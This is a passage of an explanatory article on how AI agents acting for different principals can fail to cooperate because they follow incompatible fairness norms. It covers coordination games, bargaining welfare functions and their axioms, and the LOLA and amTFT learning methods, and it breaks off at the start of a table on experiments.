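# Disagreement about norms between cooperating AI agents, and its relation to adversarial exploitation

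## Cooperation when there is more than one good outcome

Two AI agents that act for different owners can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both owners, even when both agents are trying to cooperate. This happens when the agents follow incompatible rules about which deal is fair or customary, a situation that some researchers in multi-agent learning call normative disagreement. An agent can avoid some of these failures by adapting to the other agent's rules, but a counterpart that refuses to adapt can then exploit it. Both problems can be analyzed with a small part of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

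Suppose two companies separately train agents to negotiate for them, then deploy them without agreeing on how the agents should divide the gains from a deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) starts from this situation. The paper calls the companies principals, meaning the people or organisations that build or deploy an agent and whose interests it serves. Each agent may be good at closing deals with the partners it met in training, but may still fail to close one with the other company's agent.

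Parts of this scenario already exist. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), AI agents are negotiating supplier contracts for companies. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers for a week in a marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. Other commercial agents buy without negotiating. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, describes a service through which companies give agents a budget and let them buy software without waiting for human approval.

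### Payoffs, policies and equilibria

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent's principal. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In a one-round game, a policy is a choice of action or a set of probabilities over actions. In a longer game, it has to specify how to act after every history the agent might see, and the payoff is a sum over rounds, with later rounds usually counting for less.

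The best-known game about cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives it these payoffs, with Agent 1's first in each cell:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Agent 2 friendly | Agent 2 aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 friendly** | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| **Agent 1 aggressive** | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

Agent 1 gets more by being aggressive, whatever Agent 2 does. It gets 50 instead of 30 if Agent 2 is friendly, and 20 instead of 0 if Agent 2 is aggressive. The same is true for Agent 2, so both are aggressive and each gets 20. This pair of choices is an equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. It is a bad equilibrium because both agents would prefer to get 30 each. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no agent can be made better off without making another worse off,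 so 20 each is not Pareto-optimal.

Each agent in this game is tempted to defect, but it is clear what cooperation would look like. The outcomes that give one agent 50 and the other 0 are also Pareto-optimal, but an agent that can secure 20 by itself has no reason to accept 0, and taking turns at the 50 would average only 25 each per round. Two engineers who had never met would therefore probably both aim for the outcome that gives each agent 30.

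The disagreement outcome is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement, here 20 each. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set its value to zero for both sides and measured their gains from there. How bad it is depends on the case. For a buyer and a seller, it may be a lost sale. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges imagines two parties dividing a territory, where a rejected offer means war.

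### Three coordination games

The situation changes when there are several cooperative outcomes. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with three games in which each agent picks B or S. If the picks differ, both agents get 0, which is the disagreement outcome in all three games.

| Pure Coordination | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

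| Bach or Stravinsky | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: B** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In all three games, both matching outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no agent can gain by cheating on an agreement to match, but the agents lack a way to settle on the same agreement.

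In Pure Coordination, neither principal cares which of the good outcomes the agents reach. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger game of the same kind, the lever game, in which two agents choose among ten levers and earn nothing unless they pull the same one. Agents that choose at random match one time in ten, but a single message between them solves the problem if it arrives.

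Bach or Stravinsky takes its name from two people who would each rather go to a concert together than alone, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. A message may not be enough for them to coordinate, since each has a reason to announce a different concert. Such a game is a bargaining problem, meaning that it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the agents have conflicting preferences. Nash similarly described a situation in which two people can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". Both versions of Bach or Stravinsky are bargaining problems, but Pure Coordination is not, because the agents' preferences don't conflict.

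The outcome depends heavily on who moves first. If Agent 1 visibly commits to B, Agent 2 does best to follow, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling observed of a similar game that whoever commits first wins, and that two parties who both commit by mistake lock themselves in a stalemate. Two companies risk the same stalemate if each fixes its agent's behaviour before seeing the other's.

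### What a fair coin can settle

If both agents see the same fair coin, they can play B on heads and S on tails. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, each agent then expects a payoff of 2.5, the average of 3 and 2. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the other agent follows it and a mismatch yields 0. The agents always match, so they lose no payoff to miscoordination.

Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), the reversed pair (b, a) is also attainable. Equal gains are hard to argue against in such a game, because swapping the two agents leaves the game unchanged, and any argument for (3, 2) supports (2, 3) equally well. Nash assumed equal gains in symmetric problems, and he allowed that a fair bargain might be a lottery over which agent comes out ahead.

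Even so, before they toss a coin, both agents have to accept who may decide and when the decision is final. Myerson points out that the loser would like to toss again or find another arbitrator.

In the asymmetric game, the same coin gives Agent 1 an expected 3 and Agent 2 an expected 1.5. The agents can reach (4, 1) but not (1, 4), so the argument from swapping the agents no longer works. Agent 1's principal can object that always playing B would yield a total of 5, against 4.5 with the coin. Agent 2's principal can object that the coin gives Agent 1 twice what it gives Agent 2, while always playing S would give both 2. The two sides could also use a biased coin, and each bias yields a different Pareto-optimal division between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

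The fair coin has one good defence. Nash let each person's payoffs have their own scale, so halving all of Agent 1's numbers changes nothing of substance. The outcomes 4, 1 and 2, 2 become 2, 1 and 1, 2, so the game is now symmetric and the coin gives equal shares on the new scale. Anyone who thinks that payoffs to different agents are not comparable should find the coin as convincing as before. But if the numbers are dollars of profit, halving them discards a comparison that both companies may care about, and the objections stand. Economists express such standards as welfare functions, formulas that rank joint outcomes by how good they are for the agents as a group, and reasonable formulas give different answers in this game.

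### Focal points

People often coordinate without speaking or flipping a coin. Schelling asked respondents to imagine meeting someone in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such an answer a focal point, which is an option that stands out, so that each person expects the other to choose it and to expect the same in return.

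Schelling also tried a game with the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky. If players A and B both said heads, A got $3 and B got $2; if both said tails, the amounts were reversed; otherwise neither got anything. If both held out for $3, A would say heads and B would say tails, and they would get nothing. If both chose at random, each would get $1.25 on average. In his informal sample, 16 of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, although matching on tails would have paid the B's more. If every A is paired with every B, they match about 58 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is roughly $1.66 for an A and $1.25 for a B. The focal point helped, but almost all of the improvement over random choice went to the A's.

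Which option stands out depends on who is looking and how the problem is presented. Schelling noted that his respondents might have chosen Grand Central because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut. In another of his problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without communicating. Most respondents split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most answers moved to an equal split. The sums were the same in both versions, and either split was easy to defend. Two companies whose agents learned from different data, or receive differently worded descriptions of the same deal, cannot count on the same option standing out to both.

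### Repeated play and punishment

Agents that meet many times can sustain agreements that would collapse in a single meeting. Suppose both agents in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma stay friendly until one is aggressive, after which both are aggressive in every later round. An agent that breaks the agreement gains 20 in that round, getting 50 instead of 30, but loses 10 in every later round, getting 20 instead of 30. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight an agent puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The later losses add up to 10δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 20 when δ is above 2/3, so sufficiently patient agents stay friendly. Myerson gives the same threshold.

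The threat has to be credible. It is credible in the repeated game because permanent aggression is an equilibrium, which means that an agent carrying out the punishment gains nothing by stopping alone. If both agents know that the game ends after two rounds, the threat is not credible, because they will be aggressive in the last round whatever happened in the first.

Game theorists call the general version of this reasoning the folk theorem, and it permits a wide range of arrangements. Patient agents could also sustain one in which Agent 1 is aggressive every fourth round and Agent 2 doesn't retaliate. Agent 1 would then average 35 and Agent 2 would average 22.5, both better than 20. Repetition thus brings some bargaining even into the Prisoner's Dilemma, though the game's symmetry still singles out 30 each.

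Agents in a repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky need much less policing, because an agent that departs from an agreed match gets 0 that round. But as Torges notes, repetition also gives each side a reason to hold out for its favourite. Suppose the asymmetric game has 20 rounds left, there is no discounting, and both agents have been playing B, which gives Agent 2 a payoff of 1 per round. If Agent 2 switches to S and waits, it gets 1 less than it would from B in each round until Agent 1 gives way, and 1 more in each round after that. Agent 2 therefore comes out ahead if Agent 1 gives way in fewer than ten rounds. Agent 1 can reason in a similar way about waiting for Agent 2 to return to B. If neither gives way, both get the disagreement outcome for all 20 rounds.

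### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers look for failures of this kind by changing an agent's partner. Self-play tests an agent with the partner it trained alongside or a copy of itself, while cross-play tests it with an independently produced partner. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) measure how far agents depend on arbitrary conventions from their own training by subtracting the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which agents follow because they expect others to.

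Treutlein and colleagues illustrate the gap with robots that learn in self-play to avoid collisions. The robots settle on swerving left or swerving right, more or less by chance. They never crash with their own partners, but they crash half the time with robots from other training runs.

Having several companies build agents separately is expensive, so experimenters usually run the same code several times from different random starting points and pair up the resulting agents, a test called cross-play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used it as a convenient substitute for trials with human players. Wolski and colleagues checked whether such runs can also substitute for separately written programs. They trained 176 policies with 22 versions of the code for one training method, discarded the 11 versions whose agents did badly even in self-play,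 and paired the rest in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that details of code make little difference. But every version used the same training method and trained agents toward the same goal, and two competing companies have no particular reason to share either.

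Agents do not always do worse with partners from other training runs. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five independent runs did about as well with each other as with partners from their own run.

Treutlein's robots and the Yokai players have no conflict of interest with their partners, so any convention works if everyone shares it. The robots' makers could all agree on swerving right and lose nothing. In a bargaining problem, any shared convention leaves someone worse off than another convention would. Suppose that one company's training run for the asymmetric game settles on B and another's settles on S. Both runs do well in self-play, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) respectively. But if Agent 1 from the first run plays Agent 2 from the second, both get 0 every round. Either company could fix this by adopting the other's convention,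 but switching to S would give Agent 1's principal 2 a round instead of the 4 it had planned on, and switching to B would give Agent 2's principal 1 instead of 2.

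## What it is for agents to disagree about norms

In the asymmetric game, one company can defend always playing B by pointing to its larger total payoff, and another can defend always playing S by pointing to its equal payoffs. Stastny and colleagues build their definition of normative disagreement on defences like these. They describe it loosely as "differences over principles for selecting among mutually beneficial outcomes". In their more exact definition, normative disagreement exists when principals have independently trained their agents according to inconsistent welfare functions. This definition leaves out motives and doesn't require the agents to have any concept of fairness.

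### Four welfare functions

Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ their disagreement payoffs, which are both 0 in the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky. Let M₁ and M₂ be the most that each agent could get from any agreement that leaves neither worse off than no agreement. Four common rules then give these answers:

| Rule | What it maximises | Choice in the asymmetric game | Payoffs |
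|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | always B | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | always S | 2, 2 |
| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | fair coin | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (V₁ − d₁)/(M₁ − d₁) and (V₂ − d₂)/(M₂ − d₂) | fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

To check the answers, suppose a shared random device tells both agents to play B with probability p and S otherwise. Agent 1 then expects 2 + 2p and Agent 2 expects 2 − p. The sum is 4 + p, which is highest when p is 1. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is highest when p is 0. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at 4.5 when p is one half. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the maximum payoffs are 4 for Agent 1 and 2 for Agent 2, and each agent gets three quarters of its maximum when p is one half.

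Without a shared random device, the Nash rule does not select between B and S in a single round, because the product is 4 for both. Two agents trained on the rule could then pick differently and get nothing, even though their principals agree completely about what is fair. The agents would fail because they lack a tie-break, not because they disagree about norms.

Different welfare functions also do not always clash. If one company used the Nash rule and another the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, their agents would have no trouble in this game, but they would in others. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the candidate's tariff on EU goods. In one version, the EU's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t, where t is the tariff rate, and both get 0 if the talks fail.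 The Nash rule sets the tariff at 33 per cent, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules both set it at 38 per cent, and maximising the sum of the payoffs sets it at 25 per cent.

### Why no rule has every good property

Economists compare such rules by listing properties that a good rule should have, which they call axioms. Stastny and colleagues discuss five:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome.
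- Impartiality: swapping the agents' labels doesn't change how good an outcome is.
- Scale invariance: the choice stays the same if one agent's payoffs are in different units or start from a different zero.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an outcome that the rule did not pick leaves the choice unchanged.
- Resource monotonicity: improving the available outcomes never makes an agent worse off.

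| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | yes | with a tie-break | yes | yes |
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | no | yes | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Resource monotonicity | no | without the tie-break | no | only a weaker form |

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both depend on the units used to measure payoffs. Suppose Agent 1's company measures its profit in units four times as large, so that B now pays (1, 1) and S pays (0.5, 2). The egalitarian rule then switches from S to B and the utilitarian rule from B to S, although nothing about the deal has changed. A company that relies on either rule must therefore believe that a unit of payoff means the same thing for both sides.

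The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules select the coin whatever units the payoffs are measured in. Both rules satisfy Pareto optimality, impartiality and scale invariance. In this game, those three axioms are enough to determine the choice of the coin, because halving Agent 1's payoffs makes the game symmetric.

The two rules make different recommendations if matching on B gives Agent 1 a payoff of 6 instead of 4. The Nash rule then recommends B three quarters of the time, for expected payoffs of 5 to Agent 1 and 1.25 to Agent 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule recommends B four times in seven, for about 4.29 and 1.43. Agent 2's expected payoff was 1.5 before the change, so under both rules, raising Agent 1's payoff from B leaves Agent 2 worse off. Under the utilitarian rule, Agent 1 can likewise lose when a payoff to Agent 2 rises. If Agent 2's payoff from S in the original game were 4 instead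 of 2, the rule would switch from B to S, and Agent 1's payoff would drop from 4 to 2.

The example shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule isn't resource monotonic, at least by the definition Stastny and colleagues give, though they list it as such. As Kıbrıs explains, the rule has a weaker property: an agent never loses from an improvement that leaves the other agent's best possible payoff unchanged. The Nash rule doesn't have this weaker property either.

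The egalitarian rule has a smaller problem. If the agents can get either (2, 2) or (3, 2), the worse-off agent gets 2 both times, so the rule needs a tie-break to select (3, 2). But with that tie-break, if (2, 3) also becomes available, the rule chooses a coin toss between (3, 2) and (2, 3), which is worth 2.5 to each agent, and Agent 1 loses 0.5.

No rule satisfies all five axioms, because Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies the first four, and it is not resource monotonic. Kıbrıs gives a short proof of Nash's result, which can be followed in the game where B gives payoffs of (6, 1) and S gives (2, 2). If we measure Agent 1's payoffs in units four times as large, the outcomes become (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 2), and the two agents' payoffs in every lottery between them add up to 2.5. Adding an imaginary outcome, (2, 0.5), makes the game symmetric, so an impartial and Pareto-optimal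 rule has to give each agent 1.25. The agents can still get 1.25 each when the imaginary outcome is removed, so by the independence axiom the rule must still choose that outcome. In the original units this is (5, 1.25), which is the outcome the Nash rule chooses.

Supporters of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule reject the independence axiom. Removing the imaginary outcome lowers the most Agent 1 can hope for from 8 to 6 in the original units, and these supporters think this should weaken its claim. So a dispute about rules can turn into a dispute about axioms, even when both sides fully understand the mathematics.

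### What impartiality rules out

Impartiality can still exclude some demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which the payoffs are (15, 10) if both agents choose B and (1, 11) if both choose S. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, since Agent 2 gets slightly more from S. But S has a lower total, is more unequal, and leaves its worse-off agent with 1 instead of 10.

No impartial welfare function ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10). Such a function has to score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both agents. The same argument can't be used to rank (4, 1) against (2, 2), because (4, 1) and its reversal, (1, 4), are each better than (2, 2) for one agent and worse for the other.

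Stastny and colleagues call it unreasonable or uncooperative to insist on (1, 11). They assume that principals will not deploy agents that insist on such outcomes, because the principals know they would risk getting nothing. They use "normative disagreement" only for disagreement between agents whose demands are all reasonable.

Agent 2's principal has two replies. First, it can ask for a lottery. The egalitarian rule recommends that the agents play B with probability two thirds and S with probability one third, which gives each an expected payoff of 10.33. Impartiality therefore rules out agreeing on S outright but allows a lottery that includes it. Second, the principal can question whether the two agents' payoffs are in comparable units. If a unit of Agent 1's payoff matters less than a fourteenth as much as a unit of Agent 2's, even the utilitarian sum favours S. A company could sincerely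 believe this, for instance if its own survival were at stake and the other side had little to gain or lose.

### Norms, deviations and punishments

A welfare function ranks outcomes, but an agent also has to know what to do when its partner departs from the chosen one. Social scientists usually define a norm as a rule about acceptable behaviour together with sanctions for breaking it. Stastny and colleagues turn this into a formal object, N = (Π₁ᴺ, Π₂ᴺ, p₁, p₂, Π₁ᵖ, Π₂ᵖ). For each agent it contains

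- a set of compliant policies, Πᴺ;
- a test, p, that takes the history the agent has observed and returns "true" if there has been a deviation;
- a set of punishment policies, Πᵖ.

An agent's policy is compatible with the norm if the agent follows a compliant policy whenever the test returns "false" and a punishment policy whenever the test returns "true".

In the repeated asymmetric game, one norm is that both agents always play B, even after a deviation. Continuing to play B is enough to punish the deviation, since an agent that switches to S gets 0 until it switches back. Always playing S is an equally coherent norm. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreement to stay friendly under threat of permanent aggression is also a norm. More generally, an equilibrium of a repeated game can be written as a norm in which the agreed play is compliance and the threats that sustain it are the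 punishments.

Agents can share a welfare function and still follow different norms in this sense. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma accept 30 each as the right outcome, but Agent 1 responds to a violation with three rounds of aggression and Agent 2 with permanent aggression. They may cooperate for years before this difference shows. If Agent 1 is then aggressive once by mistake, it expects peace after three rounds, but Agent 2 keeps punishing, which counts as a new violation under Agent 1's test. Both are then stuck near 20 per round, although they never disagreed about how to divide the gains. This case fits the definition of a norm but falls outside the definition of normative disagreement in terms of welfare functions.

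A policy is norm-adaptive if it can follow different norms depending on how the partner behaves. Formally, it needs a set of at least two norms and a function that assigns one of them to each possible history, with every norm in the set assigned to at least one history. A higher-order norm is a norm whose compliant policies are norm-adaptive. For example, a higher-order norm could require an agent to start with its own principal's rule, switch to a shared coin if its partner follows a different impartial rule, and punish only behaviour that no impartial rule supports. Two companies that disagree about the utilitarian and egalitarian rules could both accept this norm.

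The two companies could also disagree about how to settle their differences. One might want to flip a coin, and the other might want to defer to whichever side has less to gain. The formal definition also allows for norms about how to resolve that dispute, but it gives no reason to expect the companies to agree on those norms.

### Conventions, defection, facts and interests

The formal definition is broad enough to include some conventions. In Pure Coordination, "play B, and keep playing B if your partner deviates" has compliant policies, a test and a punishment. But an agent can follow a convention without having a view on what is acceptable. Driving on the right is a convention, and fining people who drive on the left makes it a norm too.

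When two agents have failed to coordinate, it is more useful to distinguish cases by whether their principals care which practice prevails. The makers of the swerving robots had no reason to care, but a company that considers S fair will object to "always B" even if everyone else adopts it.

An agent defects when it breaks an agreement to gain at its partner's expense. Stastny and colleagues argue that normative disagreement should be treated differently, but a partner can't always tell the two apart. Suppose that Agent 1 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma follows a norm that lets it be aggressive every fourth round, perhaps because its principal pays to run the joint project, while Agent 2 follows a norm of constant friendliness. Agent 1's aggression in round four complies with its own norm but violates Agent 2's.

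Two companies may also agree about fairness but disagree about the facts. Suppose both use the utilitarian rule in the asymmetric game, but Agent 2's company believes that S would give Agent 1 a payoff of 4 instead of 2. It calculates a total payoff of 6 for S and 5 for B, so it trains its agent to play S. Reliable sales figures would end this dispute, but they could not end one over whether to use the utilitarian or the egalitarian rule.

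This border is less clear when evidence is scarce. If nobody has sold a similar product before, the two companies may reasonably start from different assumptions about demand. Stastny and colleagues define norms broadly, partly to include rules about which beliefs an agent should act on. However, they analyze only welfare functions and leave disagreements about beliefs and world-models to later work.

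Normative disagreement differs from a conflict of interest. In the symmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, the interests conflict, but every impartial rule recommends the same fair coin, so principals who accept impartiality have nothing normative to disagree about. Agents can also disagree about norms when neither is pursuing its own principal's interest. Suppose that in the asymmetric game Agent 1's company is egalitarian and Agent 2's is utilitarian. Agent 1 plays S, which would give it 2 instead of 4, and Agent 2 plays B, which would give it 1 instead of 2. Each agent is trying to reach the outcome that is worse for its own principal, and both get 0.

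Stastny and colleagues suggest that disagreement comes in degrees, and they illustrate this with the difference between the highest utilitarian score and the highest egalitarian score. This difference is 5 − 2 = 3 in the asymmetric game, but it is still 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 in the symmetric game with a shared coin, where the two rules agree. A better measure would be how much each side loses, by its own standard, if it accepts the other's choice. In the asymmetric game, the utilitarian loses one unit of total payoff by moving from B to S, and the egalitarian loses one unit of the worse-off agent's payoff by moving from S to B. In the symmetric game, both losses are zero.

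### When the rule that seems fair also pays best

Probably few companies favour the rule that gives them less. More likely, Agent 1's company favours the utilitarian rule, which gives it 4, and Agent 2's company favours the egalitarian rule, which gives it 2. Both may be sincere. Whatever their motives, the companies trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions, so this is normative disagreement by Stastny and colleagues' definition.

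Ignoring motives is sensible for predicting what happens when the agents meet, because the payoff is 0 either way. But motives matter when deciding how to respond, because a company that believes in its rule might change its mind after hearing a good argument about fairness, while one that is only bargaining will want better terms.

One way to test whether the company really holds the utilitarian rule is to see whether it would accept a payoff of 1 without complaint when its agent is Agent 2. Its behaviour as Agent 1 is weak evidence, because a company that cared only about its own profit would also play B. The same difficulty arises with agents trained without an explicit welfare function. Stastny and colleagues sort such agents by the welfare functions that their outcomes implicitly optimise. This is a reasonable way to label outcomes, but it can't show that an agent would apply the same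 principle when doing so lowered its own payoff.

Even an openly stated rule can be ambiguous. According to Kıbrıs, Nash saw his rule as a description of what rational bargainers would end up with, while others treat such rules as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. A company could adopt the Nash rule for either reason, and if it does so only because it expects no better deal, it isn't taking a position on fairness.

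People's sincere views of fairness also tend to favour them. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis about fair pay. Some participants learned that they had worked ten hours and another person seven; others learned the reverse. In both cases the seven-hour worker received $25. On average, participants who had worked ten hours thought they should get $35.24, while those who had worked seven thought the ten-hour worker should get $30.29. The first figure is close to the $35.71 that equal hourly pay would give, and the second is about halfway between that and equal pay of $25.

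Babcock and colleagues tested whether such bias prevents agreements. They paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff received $30,560, the amount a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. The payoffs affected the students' course grades. Before negotiating, roughly half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

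| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The exercise made settlement much more likely. But the gap in the table is between predictions of what a judge would do. Those are beliefs about a fact, so the experiment doesn't directly show that different standards of fairness caused the failures to settle.

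An experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) comes closer. It used the same lawsuit and varied whether students learned their role before or after reading the evidence. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) notes that the students had to judge a fair settlement from a neutral third party's viewpoint. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reports that they also knew the other side would not see their answers, so they couldn't use those answers to influence the negotiation. When the students knew their roles from the start, plaintiffs and defendants differed significantly on what was fair, and fewer pairs settled.

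The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlement again fell when participants knew their role first, but by much less. A Bayesian analysis that included the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success. In their data, knowing their role affected settlement only by changing how participants weighed the legal arguments.

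A company can therefore sincerely hold a rule that serves its own interests and that it would have rejected in the other role. Pointing this out may not help. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues mention, telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the settlement rate. The participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Two companies in that position could each mistake the other's sincere principle for a bargaining tactic.

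## How disagreement about norms breaks cooperation between trained agents

Trained agents can make a similar mistake when one agent's test reports a violation only because its partner follows a different norm. They can also fail when neither agent's test detects a violation, because neither agent has learned how to respond to a partner that keeps choosing the other option. Stastny and colleagues observed both failures in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

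### Missing each other and punishing each other

In the repeated asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky, two agents can fail to coordinate even if neither punishes the other. Agent 1 gets 4 and Agent 2 gets 1 if both play B, each gets 2 if both play S, and both get 0 if their moves differ. Suppose Agent 1 learned to play B in training and Agent 2 learned to play S. They get 0 in the first round. Agent 1 then plays B again, because its training partner always matched B and the move was rewarded. Agent 2 repeats S for the same reason, so they get 0 in every later round too. Either agent could fix this by switching to the other's move and staying with it, but neither has a policy that does so.

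Punishment matters when following a different norm is profitable. This happens in the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma example, where Agent 1's norm allows it to be aggressive every fourth round and Agent 2's norm doesn't. Suppose both norms prescribe permanent aggression after any violation.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoffs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | friendly | friendly | 30, 30 | The two norms prescribe the same moves |
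| 4 | aggressive | friendly | 50, 0 | Agent 1 complies with its norm, and Agent 2 detects a violation |
| 5 | friendly | aggressive | 0, 50 | Agent 2 punishes, and Agent 1 detects a violation |
| 6 onwards | aggressive | aggressive | 20, 20 | Each agent punishes the other |

Each agent follows its own norm perfectly in every round, but both would have done better if they had shared either norm. Agent 2's norm gives them 30 each, and Agent 1's gives them averages of 35 and 22.5.

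### LOLA: anticipating the partner's learning

Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods already known to produce cooperation. The first, usually called LOLA, comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents, meaning the numbers that determine their policies. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can have just five: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be Agent 1's expected payoff. A naive learner repeatedly adjusts θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁, as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent takes into account that its partner is learning too. It tries to increase

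V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the next step that a naive partner would take, and η is the size of that step. For small steps, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The second term is positive when the partner's next step helps Agent 1. Agent 1 can influence that step because what the partner gains by changing its policy depends on how Agent 1 behaves. If Agent 1 cooperates more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, the partner earns more by cooperating and so learns to cooperate. This is how LOLA agents arrive at tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

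In Foerster and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent receives −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) agents averaged −1.06, even though each LOLA agent was trained to maximize only its own payoff.

The formula contains no welfare function either, so when a game has several cooperative equilibria, LOLA does not specify which one to aim for. The result can depend on the random starting point of the training run, and the two agents settle on an equilibrium together as they learn. Once training ends and the parameters are frozen, an agent can no longer influence how a new partner learns.

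### amTFT(w): a chosen welfare function and a punishment

The second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat or amTFT, does state its goal. The original algorithm maximised the agents' total payoff. Stastny and colleagues generalised it to amTFT(w), which works with any welfare function w:

1. In training, the algorithm learns a pair of cooperative policies, one for each agent, that together maximise w.
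2. It also learns a punishment policy that makes the partner's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, the agent compares the reward its partner got from its actual move with the reward the partner would have got from the cooperative move. It adds the difference to a running total called the debit.
4. If the debit grows too large, the agent punishes its partner for a limited time, which it calculates by simulating play 20 steps ahead.

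Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions. One was the utilitarian sum, V₁ + V₂. The other, which they call inequity-averse, subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards:

V₁ + V₂ − β · E|e₁ − e₂|

Here e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each agent's rewards, with older rewards counting for less, E is the expected value, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the asymmetric game, always playing B yields a total of 5 per round with a gap of 3 between the agents, while always playing S yields a total of 4 with no gap. A large enough β therefore makes S the better choice.

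The debit explains why amTFT agents don't punish each other in this game. If Agent 1 is utilitarian and Agent 2 plays S against it, Agent 2 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from B. Agent 2 gains nothing by departing from Agent 1's plan, so Agent 1 doesn't count this as a defection. Stastny and colleagues don't consider the lack of punishment a fault. The problem is that amTFT(w) can only cooperate according to w or punish, and neither helps here.

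### Four games and one score

The experiments used two games with a single obvious form of cooperation and two with competing forms.

| | One obvious form of cooperation | Competing forms of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
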